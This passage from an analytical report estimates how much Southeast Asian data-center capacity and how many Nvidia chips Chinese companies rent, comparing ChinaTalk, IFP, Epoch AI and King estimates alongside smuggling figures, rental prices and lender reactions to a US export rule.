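| Grid connections approved, TNB | 8,300 | 6 percent |
| Maximum demand of 117 data centers, the minister | 23,500 | 2 percent |

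The last column shows what share of the Malaysian industry a hypothetical Chinese tenant using 500 megawatts in Johor would represent, which ranges from almost none to nearly half depending on the count used. The size is realistic, since DayOne's Nusajaya campus is nearly as large. If that campus mostly serves ByteDance, Chinese companies could account for a larger share of the electricity in use than of live capacity.

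Counting buildings would be even less useful, because data centers vary so much in size. According to a Knight Frank table in AMRO's study, the area around Kuala Lumpur had 37 data centers with a total capacity of 107 megawatts in 2024, while Johor had 12 with a total of 397 megawatts. A Chinese company that leased three of the large ones in Johor could use as much power as all the tenants around Kuala Lumpur combined.

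### Who the future capacity is for

An unnamed source in Shanghai, who used to manage a Malaysian data center project, gave the highest figure for future Chinese demand. The source told Mustaffa that operators may have signed up for large amounts of electricity ahead of AI demand, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. The source also thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the November rule.

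This is one person's impression, though that person worked in the business. It concerns reserved power and is little evidence of who the tenants are in data centers that are already running. The source said operators reserve too much power because they want to lock in the price, and because the possible profit can outweigh the penalty for electricity they never use. Half of the minister's 23,500 megawatts would be 11,750, nearly three times CAICT's total for everything operating in the four countries, so the source's fraction should not be applied to the minister's number.

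Pipeline figures include a lot of capacity that may never be built. TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites a Knight Frank figure of 8,542 megawatts for Johor's pipeline, but Cushman & Wakefield counted only 602 megawatts under construction there and 2,486 planned. The headline of Stan's *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (2026) puts the region's planned capacity at four times what is running. S&P expects much less, and thinks Malaysia could nearly triple its capacity by 2030 if new power and water supplies arrive on time, according to Xinhua's *S&P expects Malaysia to triple data center capacity by 2030* (2026).

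US hyperscalers may account for roughly 28 percent of Malaysia's data center pipeline. After President Trump announced a plan in November to restrict US companies from building data centers overseas, the Malaysian broker Kenanga estimated that about 36 percent of US hyperscalers' overseas capacity could move home, affecting about 10 percent of Malaysia's pipeline, as reported in Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The 28 percent figure assumes that the same 36 percent share applies to US hyperscalers' capacity in Malaysia.

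That figure leaves at most about 72 percent for everyone else, including Chinese companies, Malaysian companies and projects without a tenant. It is compatible with the Shanghai source's claim, since a 28 percent American share and a 50 percent Chinese share would leave 22 percent for others. Both numbers are too uncertain for this to prove much. The American share excludes neoclouds and AI developers such as OpenAI, and Kenanga rounded its percentages.

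Recent projects suggest that American companies' part of the capacity is growing. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are leading the next expansion of AI capacity in Malaysia. According to the property news site EdgeProp, Google bought 389 acres in Port Dickson, south of Kuala Lumpur. RHB estimated that a site of that size there could hold 500 to 700 megawatts.

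Chinese-backed operators build faster, however. Huxiu reports that they finish a data center in 8 to 12 months by assembling much of it in factories, while European and American operators need 24 to 36 months. A Chinese-backed project can therefore go live a year or more before an equally large one started on the same day. This would make the Chinese share of live capacity higher than the Chinese share of the pipeline, at least for a time. The November rule may have ended that advantage for AI data centers, because a finished building without licensed chips is of little use to a tenant who wants to train models.

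### AI chips and everything else

Garcia Herrero's percentages cover all data centers, including those without advanced chips. In September 2025 McKinsey surveyed 61 hyperscalers and 334 other companies across the Asia-Pacific region. Traditional computing, storage and cloud services made up over 70 percent of their workloads, and AI around 30 percent. McKinsey expects an even split by 2030. The survey measured workloads rather than megawatts and covered far more than Southeast Asia, but it suggests that much of Southeast Asia's data center capacity has little to do with Nvidia.

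Malaysian sources describe the same mixture. According to EdgeProp, the broker MIDF pointed out in June 2025 that many data centers not built specifically for AI servers could still run them. Its example was YTL, the conglomerate whose Johor site housed the chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba. YTL had set aside 100 megawatts of a 500-megawatt site for AI, then turned 80 into colocation space because demand was rising. The colocation tenants could still have installed AI chips, so neither the original 100 megawatts nor the remaining 20 is a reliable figure for AI at the site.

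Chinese tenants may use AI more or less than other tenants do. ByteDance's rentals from Oracle suggest that they use it more, but Chinese social media and shopping services in Malaysia suggest the opposite. People in the industry told Mustaffa that the rule might not affect all data centers equally because some host such services.

In the first illustration, 46 percent of the region's live capacity was China-linked. If half of that capacity ran AI, compared with 30 percent of the rest, Chinese AI would occupy 23 percent of all live capacity and other companies' AI about 16 percent. Chinese companies would therefore use about 59 percent of the region's AI capacity. If Chinese tenants used only 30 percent of their capacity for AI, like the other tenants, Chinese AI would occupy about 14 percent of all live capacity, and the Chinese share of AI capacity would be 46 percent.

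A Malaysian utility planning its power stations would want to know Chinese tenants' share of all data center capacity, because it loses the same revenue whether a departing tenant trained models or stored videos. Nvidia would care more about their share of AI capacity, where its chips are. The remote-access control covers less capacity than either measure because it exempts recommender systems.

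## Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rented

Megawatt figures include machines other than AI chips, so several researchers have tried to estimate the number of rented chips directly. Their estimates of Chinese rentals worldwide range from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The more plausible ones are about 1 million or a little less. Cloud companies could narrow this range using their customer records, but when the newsletter ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, none would answer.

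### Adding up known clusters

In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives about 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese-made chips, more than 460,000 of legal imports, 452,000 of smuggled chips and 1,026,000 of rented ones. The total, about 2.8 million, is 14 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the leading chip designers worldwide. Rented chips were the largest category, mainly because of Southeast Asia, where the chips tend to be new and fast.

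Chipmakers report a lot about their sales to China in their accounts, but not who rents their chips in Johor, so Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation. This method replaces each uncertain number with a range. A computer draws a random value from every range, calculates a total and repeats the process many thousands of times. The median is the middle one of these totals.

He began by estimating a range for each cluster that Chinese companies were known to use in Southeast Asia. INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count is public. ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor was the largest source of uncertainty. He added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, then multiplied the sum by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. The results ranged from 600,000 to 1.8 million chips.

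As an invented example, if one draw gives 300,000 for the ByteDance cluster, 300,000 for all other known rentals and a factor of 1.5, the total is 900,000. Raising the ByteDance figure by 100,000 would raise the total by 150,000, because the factor also multiplies any error in the known clusters.

The factor for undiscovered rentals should clearly be above 1, but reports of other possible rentals don't establish whether it should be 1.2 or 3. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for computing power, but he didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed. Tan reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through clouds in third countries. Another possible case emerged three months after Zakaria's estimate. According to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in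 July that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of GB300s in Thailand, a country with few other named cases.

ChinaTalk's 90 percent confidence range for the Chinese total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is probably too wide. The low ends of the four categories add up to about 1.75 million and the high ends to about 4.8 million, but the total would reach either extreme only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction.

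Counting in H100-equivalents also distorts the comparison between rented and owned chips. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because their peak speed is low. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk notes that it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users. For that kind of work, the count understates what Chinese companies own and so overstates the importance of renting. The count could also overstate the computing power of Chinese-made chips, which may not reach their advertised speeds.

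ChinaTalk also says that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems wrong, because during training the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data center, so a delay between Shanghai and Johor hardly matters. A reader made much the same objection in the article's comments, and the Financial Times had already reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in the region.

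Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If the speech referred to 16-bit arithmetic, that is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, fairly close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counts inside China. With 8-bit arithmetic, it would be only about 800,000. The official figure presumably leaves out chips rented abroad, so it can't confirm ChinaTalk's estimate of them.

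### Working backward from demand

A day later, ChinaTalk published Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, which also arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino estimated how much work Chinese AI systems do and then how many chips this would take. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished.

Corvino first estimated that serving users takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. This covers chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses. Chips are idle some of the time, for example at night, so he assumed that 55 percent were in use at any moment. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives about 431,000 H100-equivalents.

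For training, he started with the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and raised this by half, because he thinks Chinese developers understate their computing power. He then assumed several training runs a year at each of the five largest developers, and added smaller companies, failed experiments and other kinds of models. This came to about 298 million chip-hours a year. If a training chip is in use for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, it supplies 2,336 hours, so the work needs about 128,000 chips.

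The two parts add up to about 558,000. Corvino assumed this was 20 percent of all the chips China had, since many others were in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing by 0.2 gives a total of about 2.8 million.

The result depends heavily on the 20 percent figure in that last step. At 30 percent, the total falls to 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it rises to 5.6 million. Corvino also appears to count some idle chips twice. He defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 chips he divides by it already include inference chips that are idle at that moment and training chips between runs. By his own numbers, about 271,000 chips are running at a given moment (237,000 for users and an average of 34,000 for training). Dividing that by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half his result.

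The agreement between the two articles therefore only weakly supports Zakaria's total, and it supports his estimate of rentals even less, because Corvino did not separate rented chips from owned ones. If Corvino's 20 percent refers to chips that China has purchased, as he writes at one point, it should be compared with Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million, which excludes rentals.

Corvino estimated that recommendation services such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, use about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 13 percent of the computing power that serves users. If the mix were similar abroad, the November rule's exemption for recommender systems would cover only a small part of the rentals. ByteDance's mix in Johor could easily be different, because TikTok's users are outside China.

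### How much was available to rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower limit rather than simulating a central estimate. The upper limit starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chip designers sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left about 16 million. Subtracting the computing power that US frontier developers use left about 11 million, and adjusting for Nvidia's smaller customers lowered the figure to about 9 million.

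The 9 million figure is an upper limit. Chinese companies would have reached it only by renting every available chip, leaving none for other customers such as American start-ups and European banks. It is also more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese computing power.

King's lower limit of 670,000 chips comes from reports of actual Chinese rentals. King thinks the true number is probably close to this limit if the reports are accurate. That is reasonable, though such reports miss small rentals and include chips that had not yet arrived.

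King writes that renting about 1 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, would raise China's computing power by at least 80 percent. ChinaTalk's own figures give an increase of 56 percent. King's percentage implies that Chinese companies own fewer than 1.3 million H100-equivalents, while ChinaTalk puts the number at 1.8 million. The disagreement over how much renting matters is therefore partly about how many chips are in China.

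### The Institute for Progress forecast

The most widely quoted percentages come from an October 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), ServerNews's Russian summary of South China Morning Post coverage, gives the report's main figures. IFP expected Chinese computing power to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. IFP counted Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

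Garcia Herrero quotes IFP's estimates of the rented share as 23 percent in 2026 and 32 percent in 2027. The Wall Street Journal used 24 percent for 2026, according to a Korean summary, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026). The rounded totals give 22 percent. These differences are small, but the Korean article's subheading makes a larger mistake by attributing the whole 24 percent to Southeast Asia, although the text below it correctly refers to data centers abroad.

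None of these accounts explains how IFP estimated the rentals, so its figure is harder to assess than ChinaTalk's. IFP's figure of 1 million is for the end of 2026, about eight months after the date of ChinaTalk's slightly higher estimate. Data centers in the region installed many more chips during those months. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne's Nusajaya campus alone grew by about 300,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. If Chinese companies rented much of that growth, IFP must have assumed considerably fewer rentals than ChinaTalk for the same date.

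The forecast for 2027 assumed that earlier trends would continue. Of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that IFP expected Chinese companies to gain during the year, 1.8 million, or 43 percent, would have come from renting. The November rule was designed to prevent much of this growth, so the 32 percent figure is now mainly useful as an estimate of how much computing power Chinese developers could lose because of the rule.

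### Two shares that are easy to confuse

ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies rented 36 percent of their computing power (1.03 million of 2.84 million), compared with IFP's 23 percent. Garcia Herrero says two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand "comes from Southeast Asia", presumably meaning that data centers there meet it. She attributes this only to "data", and it's unclear whether IFP is the source. If two-thirds is right, the region supplies about 24 percent of Chinese computing power by ChinaTalk's estimate and 15 percent by IFP's.

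| Estimate | Rented (millions of H100-equivalents) | Chinese total (millions) | Rented share | Southeast Asia's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, early 2026 | 1.03 | 2.84 | 36 percent | 24 percent |
| IFP, end of 2026 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 23 percent | 15 percent |
| IFP, end of 2027, without the rule | 2.8 | 8.8 | 32 percent | 21 percent |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share also has a wide range. If its figures for the other three categories are right, the rented share would be 25 percent of the Chinese total at 600,000 H100-equivalents and 50 percent at 1.8 million.

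None of these percentages is the Chinese share of Southeast Asia's data center capacity. For example, if Chinese companies have 4.6 million H100-equivalents in total and rent 700,000 of them in Southeast Asia, the region supplies 15 percent of their computing power. Those 700,000 would be 70 percent of the region's capacity if its data centers contained 1 million H100-equivalents, and 35 percent if they contained 2 million.

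The 15 percent figure helps in judging how much the November rule would hurt Chinese developers, but not how many tenants landlords in Johor might lose. That depends on the share of Southeast Asia's AI chips that Chinese companies rent, which none of the three estimates provides because none counts all the AI chips in the region. Nvidia's accounts don't provide that total either. According to Caijing, Nvidia bills about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but more than 99 percent of the chips it bills there go elsewhere.

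### From chips to megawatts

Without that total, one can still convert the rented chips into electrical power and compare the result with the region's data center capacity. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's 1.03 million is about 684,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk follows Epoch AI in counting a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, slightly more than the 2.3 used earlier. If all the chips were B200s, there would be about 274,000 of them in roughly 34,200 eight-chip servers. At 14.3 kilowatts each, the servers would draw about 490 megawatts, or about 640 megawatts with another 30 percent for cooling and other overheads.

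| ChinaTalk's estimate of worldwide rentals | B200s in Southeast Asia | Power with overheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low, 0.6 million | 160,000 | 370 MW |
| Median, 1.03 million | 274,000 | 640 MW |
| High, 1.8 million | 480,000 | 1,120 MW |

The four countries in the shipment halt had about 4,000 megawatts of live capacity at the end of 2025. The median would be about 16 percent of this, with a range of 9 to 28 percent. That would be about half of Garcia Herrero's base case of 32 percent for all China-linked capacity, which is plausible because her base case also includes capacity without AI chips. But the calculation rests on several assumptions, so it is only a rough check on her estimate.

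The power estimate depends most on the type of chip. The same 684,000 H100-equivalents would need about 1,130 megawatts if they were all H100s. Some of the rented chips are H100s, including the first ones ByteDance rented from Aolani, so 640 megawatts may be too low. But the 14.3 kilowatts assumed per server is close to the maximum it can draw, and average consumption would be lower. The estimate also assumes 30 percent for overheads, which suits a hot climate. With 20 percent, the median would be about 590 megawatts.

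The least certain input is the assumption that Southeast Asia supplied two-thirds of the rented chips. If the share were half, the median would fall to about 480 megawatts, and if it were 80 percent, the median would rise to about 760 megawatts. The region probably supplied most of the rented chips, since most of the large reported deals are there, though Tencent's deal in Japan is an exception.

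The conversion works only for chips of this generation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts for two million chips, or 4.5 kilowatts per chip, compared with about 2.3 kilowatts here. The estimate also depends on the capacity figure used. Caijing, citing the research firm Structure Research, reports more than 2,300 megawatts in Johor alone, but this is capacity under contract, and many of the chips for it may never arrive.

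### How much depends on one cluster

SemiAnalysis forecast 600 to 700 megawatts for ByteDance's largest cluster with Oracle. On the assumptions above, that would power about 260,000 to 300,000 B200s, or 650,000 to 750,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster alone would be about two-thirds the size of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese rentals worldwide, and about as large as the Southeast Asian portion of that estimate.

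| Reported rental | H100-equivalents | Compared with ChinaTalk's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance and Oracle, forecast for mid-2026 | 650,000–750,000 | 63–73 percent |
| Tencent and Oracle, if all the chips are B200s | 250,000 | 24 percent |
| ByteDance and Aolani, full order | 90,000 | 9 percent |
| Tencent in Japan | 38,000 | 4 percent |
| Tencent and Nscale in Indonesia | 15,000 | 1 percent |
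| INF Tech | 6,000 | Under 1 percent |

At their full planned size, these six rentals come to slightly more than ChinaTalk's median, even though ChinaTalk also allowed for other clusters and for undiscovered ones. Its simulation must therefore have used much less than the forecast size for the ByteDance cluster, Tencent's deals, or both. That was sensible in April 2026, because the cluster was still growing and the deal between Tencent and Oracle became public only months later.

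That deal is now a standard example of the rental business. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) cites it as a way Chinese companies were making up for a domestic shortage, in which demand exceeded 5 million AI chips and supply was 3.5 million. It also reports that data centers abroad offer Nvidia's latest chips, such as the B300. ChinaTalk's estimate already included a range for Tencent's projects in the region, but it may now be too low if Tencent gets chips like these.

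If the Nusajaya campus is the shared cluster and ByteDance uses all of it, Epoch AI's figures imply that it contributed 282,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026 and 584,000 in October. With the rest of ChinaTalk's estimate unchanged, this growth would raise worldwide rentals from 1.03 million to 1.33 million H100-equivalents, and their share of Chinese computing power from 36 to 42 percent. If ByteDance rents nothing there, rentals would fall to about 740,000 and the share to 29 percent.

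The same uncertainty affects the megawatt figures. In this example, a single campus accounts for 282,000 of the 684,000 Southeast Asian rentals in January, or 41 percent. Better information about one tenant in Johor would probably improve the regional estimate more than a new survey of neoclouds, even though ChinaTalk considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market.

### Rented and smuggled chips

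Chinese companies may have obtained almost as much computing power from smuggled chips as from rented ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is close to King's lower limit for rentals and about two-thirds of ChinaTalk's median.

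Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. One starts from allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then increased the result to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the total. The median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

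Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding an allowance for chips that bypassed these sellers gave a median of about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two methods and gives more weight to the allegations, which include specific quantities.

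A few large cases account for most of the smuggling estimate, just as a few large clusters account for most of the rentals. In Epoch AI's list of allegations, the Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly nine-tenths of the total. In ChinaTalk's simulation, the news about Supermicro raised the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

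Trade statistics offer some independent support. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. A gap this large is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that are common in countries' trade records.

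SemiAnalysis's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's, partly because it was published in December 2026, while Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. Nanos and colleagues believe 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips ended up in China, which would equal roughly 0.9 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip model and whether the power includes cooling. IFP's estimate is in between, at roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. It attributes about 22 percent of Chinese computing power in 2026 to smuggled chips, almost exactly as much as it attributes to renting.

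Rented chips are probably more useful for training than smuggled ones, because they sit together in large clusters and the cloud company can get them repaired. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips. But smuggled chips are harder for Washington to take away, because threatening to cut off future supplies has little effect on a data center in China that was never supposed to have Nvidia's chips.

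Megaspeed could belong in both the smuggling and rental estimates. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found servers containing about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, while the chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary ran for Alibaba in Johor count as rented. If some of the missing chips were in a warehouse or another data center outside China, the smuggling estimate would fall. The rental estimate might also rise if Chinese customers were using those chips.

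## What prices, lenders and operators did around the rule

If Chinese companies rented a large part of Southeast Asia's AI chips, a threat to cut them off should quickly have led them to try to sign contracts early, lowered rents once they could no longer sign, and made banks hesitate to lend to operators that depended on Chinese customers. All three happened to some extent in November 2026, but rents had begun to fall before the rule, and other factors were also depressing the market.

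### The rush to reserve capacity

On November 12, four days before BIS filed the November rule, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia chips abroad because they feared that the scandal around Jensen Huang would lead Washington to restrict remote access. The Business Times carried the report as *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), but "rush" overstates what the three unnamed sources described. They said a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to reserve capacity, some companies had contacted data center operators, and smaller AI developers were considering it.

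None of these steps is a signed contract. The report is decent evidence that Chinese companies valued the rentals and expected to lose them, but it doesn't show how many chips they wanted. A contract signed that week would have given them little extra time, because even operators that already had large Chinese customers got only 90 days to obtain a license.

### Rents for the B300

The best price data are for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200. Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, says it tracks more than 200 data center companies. The hourly rent for one B300 on its index fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026).

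Ronit Jain, the start-up's chief executive, blamed the loss of Chinese customers. He said that Asia-Pacific neoclouds that sold to Tencent and other Chinese companies had excess capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US". Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, adds that these neoclouds were looking for customers in Western Europe and that Jain expected rents to keep falling.

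Jain is the only source for this explanation, and he named neither the sellers nor the buyers. His company also stands to gain if operators need help finding new customers. By his own account, rents had started to fall during October, after rising steadily from $4.55 a year earlier. New supply seems a likelier cause of that decline than anticipation of the rule. Operators could have seen the rule coming, since the press had reported the plan in August, but Tencent's $7 billion deal with Oracle became public in October, so at least one very large Chinese renter was still signing contracts.

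EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports another index, which put B300 rent at $10.85 an hour on November 28. That is about 50 percent above Liquid Compute's figure from four days earlier, so the two indexes evidently measure different things. In the week before November 28, B300 rents fell while B200 rents rose to $9.52, and rents for the older H100 and H200 also rose. A general collapse in Chinese demand should have lowered B200 rents too, because the best-documented Chinese clusters in the region use that generation. Perhaps Chinese companies kept renting the chips they already had, and operators were left with new B300s bought for future Chinese customers, but one week of prices is too little to tell.

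The weakness may not have been confined to Asia either. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks, without limiting it to Asia. Yet Stan cites supply chain sources who put the wait for new B300 orders at 26 to 40 weeks. Both can be true if some buyers can't use the servers they ordered while others are still waiting for theirs.

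Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen. If the server contains the usual eight chips, that is $425,000 per chip, enough to rent one around the clock for almost seven years at $7.19 an hour. A company that could easily rent abroad would be unlikely to pay that much. The price suggests that Chinese companies still wanted the chips, although stricter action against smuggling would also have raised it.

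### What a 7 percent fall can measure

The number of chips available to rent changes little within a few weeks, so when some renters leave, owners cut the price until other customers take the chips. How far the price falls depends on how many renters leave and how much more other customers rent as it drops.

Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of 1 percent raises demand by about 2 percent. If the supply of chips is fixed and nothing else changes, a price drop from $7.72 to $7.19 means the departing renters accounted for 1 − (7.19/7.72)^e of demand, where e is the remaining customers' elasticity.

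| Elasticity of other customers' demand | Share of demand that left |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.5 percent |
| 1 | 7 percent |
| 2 | 13 percent |
| 5 | 30 percent |

The price fall could therefore have happened whether the Chinese share was small or large. If Jain is right about the cause, the fall does show that Chinese demand mattered at the margin, meaning that operators had counted on Chinese customers to rent their last available chips and the next customers would only pay less.

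Even with a known elasticity, the formula would give only the share of demand that had disappeared by November 24. Most existing Chinese renters had probably not left by then, since their operators have until February to obtain licenses. The market also extends beyond Southeast Asia. If a neocloud in Singapore can rent its chips to an American company, its price depends on American demand too. King put the upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented worldwide at 9 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk estimated that they actually rented about 1 million. On these figures, Chinese companies made up perhaps 11 percent of the world market, so their departure might lower rents only modestly even if they had used most of the AI chips in Johor.

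The rule's remote-access control pushes rents down by removing customers, but its country license requirement pushes them up by holding back new servers, which makes the chips already in the region scarcer.

### Loans to operators with Chinese tenants

Lenders reacted faster than the rental market and gave clearer reasons. By November 17, a day after BIS filed the rule, several bankers reviewing deals tied to Chinese customers had withdrawn from the deals or put them on hold, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). The shipment halt became public nine days later, so they could not have been reacting to it.

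On November 25 Bloomberg reported trouble with four loans worth a combined $7.8 billion. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) notes that nobody had reported a cancellation. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) names three of the borrowers, and a Chinese summary, CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), also names Aolani. Reuters later reported two more cases, which appear in AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

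| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance, at some Malaysian sites | Delayed bringing in more lenders |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance is its main known customer | Asked further questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba, in Malaysia | At least one bank declined |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Tencent, expected in Thailand | A private credit fund stepped back |
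| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Stalled, with no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu, in South Korea | Asked whether it needs a license |

Bridge accounts for 85 percent of the $7.8 billion, so the total mostly reflects one company's difficulties. GMI Cloud's loan matters because it was meant to pay for Nvidia chips that Tencent would use in Thailand, where journalists had previously named few Chinese renters.

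PaleBlueDot and Zankore help distinguish the two parts of the rule. PaleBlueDot is a Californian company and its site is in South Korea, so the country license requirement doesn't apply. Its lenders can only be worried about the remote-access control, and therefore about its Chinese customer, the social media company Xiaohongshu. Garcia Herrero also mentions that deals in Japan were already under review. Chinese tenants worried lenders even in countries that BIS had not listed.

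Zankore is an Indonesian neocloud that Nvidia is developing with Nokia and Indosat, the company that housed INF Tech's chips. Its lenders, including Citigroup and ING, asked whether the chips could legally be shipped to Indonesia and whether Zankore could rent them out remotely. The country license requirement would be enough to stall this loan even if Zankore had no Chinese customers. If the shipment halt also applies to Zankore, Nvidia is delaying its own project, which is more consistent with obeying a rule than with choosing to avoid risky buyers.

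A Singapore lawyer told Reuters that lenders may now require a borrower to show a US license before it can draw money for chips. Operators could in turn ask each customer whether its ownership has changed and who will use the computing power. An operator that loses a big tenant still has to pay for reserved power, construction and interest, the lawyer said.

### Who lent the money

Garcia Herrero, of the French bank Natixis, counts $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) for Southeast Asian data centers since 2023. Garcia Herrero attributes 31 percent (about $15 billion) to Southeast Asian banks, 19 percent (about $9 billion) to European banks and 12 percent (about $6 billion) to Chinese banks. The other 38 percent came from other or unidentified lenders.

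Garcia Herrero could identify only $3.6 billion, or 7.5 percent of the total, as going to projects that get more than 80 percent of their revenue from Chinese sources. She estimates that a much larger share of live capacity, 32 percent, is China-linked. The figures are compatible because the $3.6 billion would exclude a data center that gets half its revenue from ByteDance. She also attributes the low number partly to scarce data.

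Chinese banks have lent much more to the tenants themselves. She writes that 15 of them pledged $18.9 billion, or 64 percent, of a syndicated loan to ByteDance that was reportedly meant for data centers in Southeast Asia. The loan, about $30 billion in all, can't be part of the $48 billion, because Chinese banks account for only about $6 billion of that larger total. If ByteDance spends the money in the region, loans to operators are a poor measure of how much of the construction serves Chinese companies.

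Before November, lenders were willing to accept the risk of Chinese tenants. In 2025, banks including DBS, UOB and Standard Chartered lent DayOne 15 billion ringgit (about $3.6 billion) for its Johor data centers, and in March 2026 DayOne was trying to double the loan, according to TechNode Global. ByteDance was already DayOne's largest customer. CFi.CN reports that after the rule, DayOne paused its plan to list shares in the United States, and DBS's effort to transfer the risk on about $1 billion of loans slowed.

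Bankers told Reuters that lenders were more cautious but were not withdrawing from the market. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region had raised $36.9 billion for data centers in 2026 by December 2, up 45 percent on 2025, according to the data company Dealogic. But the rule had been in force for only two weeks of that period, so the total is almost no guide to its effect. Nvidia has offered some cloud companies financial guarantees and promised to rent computing power from them, which may keep lenders willing to finance projects they would otherwise refuse.

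### Full buildings in Johor

Johor's colocation operators had a vacancy rate of 0.7 percent, the lowest of the main Asia-Pacific markets, according to Cushman & Wakefield figures cited by Caixin. The rate for the whole region fell from 10.9 percent in the second half of 2025 to 10.3 percent in the first half of 2026, Cushman & Wakefield (2026) reported.

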